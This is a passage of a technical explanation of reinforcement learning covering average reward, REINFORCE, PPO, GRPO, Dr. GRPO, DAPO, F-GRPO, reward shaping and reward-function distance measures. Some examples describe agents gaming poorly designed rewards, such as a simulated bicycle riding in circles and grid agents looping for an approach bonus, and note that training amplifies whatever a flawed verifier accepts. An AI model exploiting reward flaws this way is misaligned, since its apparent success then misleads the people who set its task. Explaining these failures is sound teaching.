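Sutton and Barto argue that discounting should have no role in defining continuing tasks when the agent uses function approximation. If the agent cannot clearly tell states apart, it has to judge a policy by averaging the discounted returns over time. Each reward then counts once in full, once multiplied by γ, once by γ², and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). The average is therefore r(π)/(1 − γ) for every policy, and γ has no effect on the ranking. In the machine example, the discounted value for long jobs is 1.43 at the start of a job and 3.57 halfway through, so the average over time is 2.5, compared with 1.67 for short jobs. The argument doesn't apply when the designer cares about a particular starting state or prefers early rewards.

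To learn under this criterion, the agent subtracts an estimate of the average reward, R̄, instead of discounting:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ − R̄ + V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ).

The values now measure how much better a state is than average. For the long job, the value of being halfway is 1.5 higher than the value of being at the start. The equations determine only this difference, so values of 0 and 1.5 satisfy them, and so do 10 and 11.5.

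The mathematics is harder because, without γ, the Bellman step is no longer guaranteed to shrink errors. Earlier analyses of average-reward Q-learning that did not assume a contraction needed samples in proportion to ε⁻⁶ or ε⁻⁹ for an error of ε, so halving the error took at least 64 times as many samples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, reduced this to four times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their version, the system stays in its current state with probability ½ at each step, which leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the errors shrink under a specially constructed measure. The proof requires one state that the agent can eventually reach from anywhere under every fixed policy.

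Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, assumed a weaker condition. Relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning subtracts a reference number (for example, the current estimate for one fixed state and action) from each target to keep the values from drifting together. They proved that after n rounds the learned policy's expected shortfall in average reward is at most a constant divided by n. The proof uses the fact that non-optimal policies in a finite problem have a smallest possible shortfall, Δ, so any policy that falls short by less than Δ must be optimal.

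The constant can be enormous because it includes the sixth power of a number that is at least 1 + 1/Δ. If Δ is 0.01, that factor alone exceeds 10¹². The result also assumes that every round updates every state and action, which is possible with a simulator but not for an agent that learns from a single stream of experience.

Some of the difficulty with average reward may come from worst-case analysis rather than from the criterion itself. In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) showed that with a known model, errors shrink geometrically in both the discounted and the average-reward case if a single policy is best and it leads to the same set of recurring states from any start. For TD learning from experience, *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) finds that the average-reward theory still has more restrictions, including assumptions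 that rule out storing values in an ordinary table.

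## Learning from reward by adjusting the policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning changes behaviour only through its value estimates. Policy-gradient methods suit language models because no program could compare the values of all possible responses to a prompt.

The policy π(a|s) has parameters θ and changes smoothly with them. The gradient ∇ of a quantity lists how much that quantity would rise for a small increase in each parameter. The method estimates the gradient of the expected return and moves the parameters a small step in that direction.

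### Deriving the policy gradient

The simplest case has one action per attempt, as in the question example. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a|s) × R(s, a), summed over all actions a.

The reward function doesn't contain θ, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ R(s, a) × ∇π(a|s).

For a language model this sum covers every possible response, which is far too many to compute. But the derivative of ln x is 1/x, so ∇π(a|s) = π(a|s) × ∇ln π(a|s), and therefore

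∇J = Σ π(a|s) × R(s, a) × ∇ln π(a|s) = E[R × ∇ln π(A|s)].

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy itself samples, so the agent can estimate it by acting. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, from 1992, does this. It samples an action a, receives a reward r and makes the update

θ ← θ + α × r × ∇ln π(a|s),

where α is the learning rate. Statisticians call ∇ln π(a|s) the score. It is the direction in which the sampled action becomes more likely, and the reward only multiplies it. A reward of 1 makes the action more likely, a reward of −1 makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 leaves the parameters as they were.

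The algorithm therefore never differentiates the reward function. A unit test either passes or fails, so its result has no useful gradient, but REINFORCE needs only the result. The reward could also come from a program that nobody can inspect or from a person pressing a button. Mistaken rewards have the same effect as correct ones, so training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*.

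The derivation extends to longer attempts. The probability of an attempt is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The agent can therefore learn without knowing the environment's dynamics. Each action's score is multiplied by the return that follows it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. (Discounting adds a factor of γᵗ, which most programs leave out.) For a language model, the actions can be tokens (words or pieces of words), and a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

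### One question and one parameter

Suppose that a single parameter controls the success probability through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and treat "correct" and "wrong" as the only two actions. The score is then 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. If the rewards are R₁ and R₀, the expected gradient is

p × R₁ × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × R₀ × (−p) = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. On the harder question, θ rises 25 times more slowly on average because 99 attempts in 100 earn no reward and leave θ unchanged. If the model never answers correctly, θ never changes. The gradient is just as small at p = 0.99 because, although nearly every attempt earns a reward, each rewarded attempt has a score of only 0.01.

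### Baselines

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 11 and 10 give the same expected gradient as 1 and 0, but the individual updates are much larger. At p = 0.5 and with α = 1, rewards of 11 and 10 mean that a correct answer moves θ by 5.5 and a wrong one moves it by −5. The average update is still 0.25, but a single wrong answer takes p from 0.5 to below 0.01.

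The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before multiplying by the score. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the subtracted part averages to zero:

E[b × ∇ln π(A|s)] = b × Σ π(a|s) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = b × ∇Σ π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline b may depend on the state but not on the sampled action, because otherwise it could not move outside the sum. With b = 10.5 in the example, a correct answer moves θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the variance falls to zero.

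How much a baseline lowers the variance depends on its size. Since the average update is fixed, the variance is smallest where the average of (r − b)² × score² is smallest. For one parameter this happens at

b* = E[r × score²] / E[score²],

and, if b* is positive, any baseline between 0 and 2b* gives a lower variance than no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, b* works out at 1 − p. The usual choice, the expected reward p, therefore helps only when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.9 it raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.058, because the occasional wrong answer then causes a large update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, repeat the common statement that any baseline independent of the action reduces variance, which is true only of a well-chosen one.

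### Actor-critic methods and PPO

When the baseline is the value V(s), the score is multiplied by an estimate of the advantage. An actor-critic method learns the policy, called the actor, alongside a second model of V(s), called the critic. The critic is often trained on TD errors.

The critic can also replace the observed return. In the corridor, the agent that tosses a coin has values of about 0.61 in cell 1 and 0.74 in cell 2. If it steps forward from cell 1, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.74 − 0.61 ≈ 0.06, and if it waits, the error is about −0.06. Both actions earn a reward of 0, but the actor learns to prefer stepping forward before the agent reaches the exit. However, errors in the critic now bias the gradient, which they don't do when the critic is only a baseline. Many programs combine the TD errors of several later steps, which reduces this bias but brings back some of the variance.

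Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is an actor-critic method that uses each batch of experience for several updates. After the first update the samples come from an outdated policy, so PPO weights each by the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where π_old is the policy that produced the samples. A large ratio means that the policy has already moved far on the evidence of that sample. PPO therefore maximises the average of

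min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once ρ reaches 1.2, so the sample has no further effect. With a negative advantage it stops having an effect once ρ falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example to 1.3 for a bad action, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the sample still pushes the probability down. Clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays within the range, since updates from other samples can carry it further.

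### Comparing responses to the same prompt

For a language model, the critic is usually another network about the same size as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must estimate a value at every token but the reward normally arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives these two reasons for omitting the critic. The alternative is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compute the baseline from their rewards.

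The leave-one-out method (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. For a correct response, the other seven rewards average 1/7, so its advantage is 6/7 ≈ 0.86. For a wrong one, they average 2/7, so its advantage is about −0.29. The baseline doesn't include the response's own reward, so the proof above applies.

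Subtracting the average of all eight rewards gives 0.75 and −0.25 instead. Including the response's own reward in the average only multiplies every advantage by 7/8, or (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels the difference.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, adds a division:

1. Sample G responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Obtain a reward for each response.
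3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Give this advantage to every token of the response.
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the responses.

The original version also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a trained reward model rather than a verifier. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The researchers made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the clipping had no effect.

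In step 4, sound reasoning in a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step, which makes the advantages differ within a response. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, keep the shared advantage but update on only an opening part of each response, of random length, because they observed that the chance of success often settles well before a response ends. A token with a 25% chance of being in that part counts four times as much when it is included, which keeps the average update the same. They report large savings in computation and memory at comparable accuracy.

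### GRPO on eight responses

With rewards of 1 and 0 and k correct responses out of G, the mean is k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. For two correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs divide by G − 1 when they compute σ, which gives 1.62 and −0.54.)

| Correct out of 8 | σ | GRPO advantages: correct, wrong | Advantages without dividing by σ | Update size with GRPO | Update size without dividing by σ |
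|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, none | 0, none | 0 | 0 |

If the responses are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero. A correct response has the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, because its reward is then the most standard deviations above the mean.

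The last two columns come from a result by Bay and Yearick. The advantages of the correct responses add up to k(G − k)/(Gσ), and those of the wrong responses add up to minus the same amount. Dividing by G gives k(G − k)/(G²σ), which equals σ. Leaving aside clipping and response length, the whole group's update is therefore

σ × (average score of the correct responses − average score of the wrong ones).

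In the one-parameter example, the bracketed term is (1 − p) − (−p) = 1, so θ moves by σ when α = 1. Without the division, it moves by σ².

### What Dr. GRPO changes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases in GRPO and removes the terms that cause them. It calls the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

The first bias comes from averaging over the tokens of each response. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Averaging therefore discourages wrong responses less per token when they are long, and encourages correct responses more per token when they are short. Dr. GRPO gives every token the same weight regardless of response length.

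DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong responses from getting longer without reducing performance. They also found the same division by length in several popular PPO programs, although it is not part of the PPO objective.

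The second bias comes from dividing by σ, which gives relatively more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In the table, evenly split groups have the largest updates under both methods, but a group with one correct response has 66% of the effect of an evenly split group under GRPO and only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

Dividing by σ also changes what the algorithm maximises. As groups get larger, the expected GRPO update in the one-parameter example approaches √(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p with respect to θ. For Dr. GRPO, the expected update approaches p(1 − p), the slope of p. At p = 0.01, these updates are about 0.1 and 0.01. Dr. GRPO therefore better suits a designer who wants the highest average success rate, while GRPO gives relatively more weight to questions that the model rarely solves.

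Bay and Yearick compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 questions, each with its own sigmoid parameter and a starting difficulty taken from real mathematics problems. After 150 rounds with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the questions had an average success probability of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The simulation leaves out the main complication of a real model, which is that all questions share the same parameters. GRPO's updates are also at least twice as large for any mixed group, so with equal learning rates some of its lead would come from bigger steps.

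Choosing between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO made little difference on a real but small model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports runs of 80 training steps on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, and a single GRPO run reached 0.526. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ from each other by about as much as the better one differs from the GRPO run.

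### What DAPO changes

*DAPO* (2025) keeps the division by σ but makes four other changes. The most important for the eight-response example is dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. If each response is independently correct with probability p, a group of G responses is discarded with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is below 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05.

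Unmixed groups, which produce no update, are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unmixed. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many samples. Discarding an unmixed group loses nothing, but replacing it requires more samples. In the simulation, DAPO learned fastest per round but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

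DAPO also changes the clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before its sample stops having an effect, but a rare token's can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012. DAPO sets the upper limit separately so that a probability can rise by a larger proportion than it can fall. With an upper limit of 1.3, for example, the rare token could reach 0.013. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that this is meant to encourage exploration by letting improbable tokens gain more.

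DAPO's remaining two changes deal with length. The first divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each response's own length, so a response of 1,000 tokens has ten times the total weight of one with 100. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO applies no length scaling. Both methods avoid the weaker push on long wrong responses, but under DAPO a token still counts for less if its group contains many tokens. DAPO's last change adds a term to the reward function that discourages overly long responses.

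### F-GRPO and rare correct solutions

Removing these biases doesn't stop the policy from concentrating on a few ways of answering. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with several methods and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

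| Method | Group size | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| DS-GRPO, a rival method | 8 | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled the success rate on a single try. But given 256 tries, the trained model solved fewer questions than the untrained one.

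Plyusov and colleagues trace this to correct solutions that are missing from the group. A mixed group produces an update even when it lacks some kinds of correct solution. The update makes the sampled correct responses more likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, correct responses outside the sample can become less likely. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and one unusual correct method accounts for 5% of all responses. By their formula, the chance that a group is mixed but lacks this method is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups are often unmixed and so produce no update, while large groups usually include the unusual method. Measured pass@256 is also worst at an intermediate group size, eight, though the formula cannot predict where the low point will fall in a real model.

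F-GRPO gives less weight to questions that the model already answers well. It multiplies every advantage in a group by a power of the share of wrong responses, usually the square root. With two correct responses out of eight, the factor is √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so the advantage changes from +1.73 to +1.5 for correct responses and from −0.58 to −0.5 for wrong ones. With seven correct, the factor is 0.35, and the advantages shrink from +0.38 and −2.65 to +0.13 and −0.94.

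With groups of eight, this raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6% and pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. GRPO reached about the same pass@256 with four times as many samples. Plyusov and colleagues also applied the factor to DAPO and CISPO, using three models. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and model, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points, and pass@1 never fell.

The factor also makes the updates smaller overall. The run with a lower learning rate matched F-GRPO's average reduction without favouring any group, and it recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points of pass@256. Most of that gain on Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to come from changing the policy less. The remaining 1.1 points and a lead of 0.8 points in pass@1 are the evidence for weighting groups by difficulty.

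## Rescaled, shifted and supplemented rewards

F-GRPO and Dr. GRPO change how an algorithm weights the rewards it receives. Designers also change the rewards themselves, for example to put several tasks on one scale or to guide an agent that has not yet succeeded. Some of these changes leave the best policy unchanged, while others amount to setting a different task.

### Multiplying and adding constants

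Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the exit of the corridor gives 10 instead of 1, the shortest route has a return of 8.1 and a route with one wait has 7.29.

Adding a constant is less safe. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step in the corridor, the shortest route has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, but an agent that wanders forever collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For every policy, the new return is 10 minus 8 times the old one, so the addition reverses the ranking of policies.

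Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best because the agent stops receiving the constant when the attempt ends. With a constant c, the new return is (1 − 9c) times the old one plus 10c, so leaving quickly is still best if c is below 1/9. Subtracting a constant can instead make the agent end the attempt too early. Suppose cell 1 also has a trapdoor that ends the attempt without a reward. If 0.5 is subtracted at every step, the trapdoor gives a return of −0.5 and walking to the exit gives −0.545, so the agent does better by taking the trapdoor.

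Adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank if every attempt has the same length, as in the question example. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, because the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy.

### Potential-based shaping

An agent that moves at random through a long corridor may go a long time without any reward, and a bonus for approaching the exit would help it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such a bonus without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

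F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Over an attempt of three steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, however long the attempt is. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the attempt never ends, the total is the same as long as the potentials are bounded, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state.

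The table shows the additions for two potentials in the corridor. The first potential is minus the number of steps to the exit, and the second is the optimal value of each cell.

| Action | Original reward | Added reward, Φ = −3, −2, −1 | Added reward, Φ = 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward from cell 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Step forward from cell 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Step forward from cell 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
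| Wait in cell 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| Wait in cell 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| Wait in cell 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With the first potential, the shortest route earns an extra 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. An agent that waits in cell 1 forever also earns an extra 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, but never collects the original reward. The second potential makes the task much easier to learn. Every correct step has a total reward of 0 and every wait has an immediate negative reward, so the agent no longer has to trace a distant reward back to its first move.

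Klassen (2016) goes through a second proof, based on the Bellman equation, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*(s, a) gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, their ranking doesn't change. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

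The rule that final states have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook, but it explains what went wrong with the extra 1 per step. A potential of −10 in every cell adds −9 + 10 = 1 for each step inside the corridor, but 10 for the step to the exit. That last addition makes up for all the later ones the agent gives up by leaving, which a constant bonus doesn't do. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyses shaping in tasks that end.

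The best-known failure of an unsafe bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each step gives −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back total (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. An agent can repeat this indefinitely and eventually collect more than 100. If the bonus is a difference of potentials, the step back also loses 3, so the two steps total −2. With discounting, some steps around a loop may still have positive additions, as *A Unified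 Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, only potential-based additions are safe in every environment. Suppose a designer's bonus is 0.2 higher for one of two actions that lead to the same state. If the original reward is 0.1 higher for the other action, the bonus reverses the choice. The result applies only if the designer knows nothing about the environment. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 per step without the compensating adjustment on the last step is not potential-based, but it is harmless because 0.1 is below 1/9.

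### Which reward functions are equivalent

Researchers later asked which reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This is a stricter requirement than having the same best policy. If three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, swapping the last two rewards keeps the same best answer but reverses the order of the other two. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests preserving the whole ranking, because practical algorithms often stop at a policy that isn't the best.

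Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give the exact condition for a fixed environment. Two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

- multiplication by a positive constant;
- potential-based shaping;
- S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states but keeps the average for each state and action.

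For example, the can-collecting robot has a 0.9 chance of success when it searches on a low battery, so rewards of 2 for success and −3 for failure average 1.5. Rewards of 5 and −30, or of 1 and 6, have the same average, so every policy has the same value under all three pairs. If the battery ages and the chance of success falls to 0.5, the averages become −0.5, −12.5 and 3.5.

According to the 2022 paper, this is a problem for learned reward functions. If the training data determines rewards only up to S′-redistribution, the average reward in a new environment can be any number for every state and action whose dynamics differ there. This result requires that the reward can vary with the next state.

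The same paper compares what different kinds of data reveal about a reward. If a person always picks the attempt with the higher return, their choices reveal only the order of the returns. Returns of 3, 2 and 0 have the same order as 3, 1 and 0, but the middle outcome is better than a coin toss between the other two under the first set and worse under the second. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, their choices can also reveal how large the differences are. In a common model, the person picks the better of two attempts 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Learning the differences this way requires unlimited data and a person whose mistakes follow the model exactly.

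### The distance between two reward functions

Researchers who fit a reward function to data want to know how far it is from the intended one. Subtracting the two functions is misleading, because R and 100R differ greatly but rank policies identically, while 0.01R and −0.01R differ little but rank policies in opposite order. A useful distance should be zero between equivalent functions even if their values differ. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) uses the mathematical term pseudometric for such a distance.

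Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first such measure, EPIC. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random states and actions. If one puts a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into this formula, everything cancels, so shaping has no effect on the result. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. This is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for opposite functions.

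Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it also includes impossible steps, such as a jump from cell 1 to the exit. The training data for a learned reward function contain no such steps, so its rewards for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DARD, which samples next states from the environment's dynamics.

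Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution. The STARC measures do, and one version has a simple interpretation. It replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value under some fixed policy. This is the advantage of action a under that policy. The method then divides the table of advantages by its overall size and measures the distance between the two results.

In the corridor, the agent that tosses a coin in each cell has advantages of about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 for stepping forward from cells 1, 2 and 3, and the negatives of these values for waiting. Potential-based shaping leaves all six advantages unchanged, so the distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0. Adding 1 to the reward at every step multiplies them all by −8, so when each table of advantages is divided by its size, the new table is the exact negative of the original.

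Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on regret. Regret here is the true return lost by switching to a policy that the other reward function prefers, as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large distance means high regret is possible. EPIC also has a regret bound, but that bound grows with the size of the individual rewards, which shaping can increase without affecting any decision.

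They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC measure. Estimates from samples are harder to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one. These estimates are in the right order, but 0.90 on its own would suggest a serious difference where there is none.

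### The same best policy, learned at different speeds

Two reward functions can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how quickly an agent finds it, or whether the agent finds it at all. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on two small navigation tasks, changing only the added reward. Each task uses a 9 × 9 grid with a barrier that has one opening. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and the lava ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The agent sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory.

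One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The third kind of bonus, like the one in the bicycle experiment, rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalise moving away. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

| Barrier and view | No added reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Approach bonus |
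|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 agents with the approach bonus learned either task. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and gives a discounted total of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives an original reward of at most 1. The straight-line potential uses the same distances, but the agent loses the bonus when it retreats.

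The shortest-path potential helped most with lava. Without it, agents soon learned to avoid dying but often failed to find the opening, which the potential guides them through. On the wall task with the larger view, agents already learned quickly without it, so there was little room for improvement.

Shaping also made the agent enter lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of attempts in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. Both potentials start at −1 and rise towards 0 at the goal, but lava also has a potential of 0 because it is a final state. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential adds 0.5 for stepping into lava and only about 0.12 for the best step forward. These additions balance out over a whole attempt, but an agent that has just begun to learn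 responds to the immediate gain. This would matter on a real robot, where a fall during training costs money regardless of the final policy.

In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops. The potential gives a small bonus even for standing still, like the 0.3 for waiting in the corridor, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the researchers leave the cause open. The exact failure rates are uncertain because there were only ten runs per condition, on two small grids.

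For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are the potentials. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to correct where it is wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

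### Clipping, normalisation and centring

Large or uneven rewards make it hard to choose a learning rate. Clipping them to between −1 and 1, as in DQN, lets designers use the same settings for games with very different scores. Unlike rescaling, however, clipping makes all rewards above 1 equal. In the earlier example of the machine that chooses between jobs, clipping reduces the long job's reward from 3 to 1, or 0.5 per step. The short job still earns 1 per step, so the best policy changes. Dividing both rewards by 3 would also keep them within the limits, but the long job would still earn more per step (0.5 versus 0.33).

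Designers often don't know the range of rewards in advance. Adaptive normalisation estimates their spread, or the spread of returns, during training and divides by it. At any moment this is multiplication by a positive constant, so the best policy stays the same. But the constant changes as the agent learns. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.1, and a correct answer receives 10 after the division. When the model succeeds half the time, the same answer receives 2. A critic trained on the earlier numbers has to adjust even if the task is the same. (GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.)

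Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents used adaptive normalisation, so adding a shaping term could change the size of the original reward they received. The paper lists this as one possible cause of the unexplained loops but does not test it. Some normalisers also subtract the mean. This amounts to adding a constant at every step, which is risky when attempts can end early.

In a task that never ends, the subtraction is safe and can be useful. Reward centring subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward but keeps the discounting. If the machine always chooses the long job and γ is 0.99, the values are about 149.2 at the start of a job and 150.8 halfway through. A neural network whose estimates begin near 0 has to learn the common part, 150, as well as the difference of 1.5 that helps it choose. Subtracting the average reward of 1.5 changes the values to −0.75 and 0.75,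 which still differ by 1.5. Adding 100 to every reward raises the ordinary values by 10,000 but doesn't change the centred ones.

### Trial and error, by people and by language models

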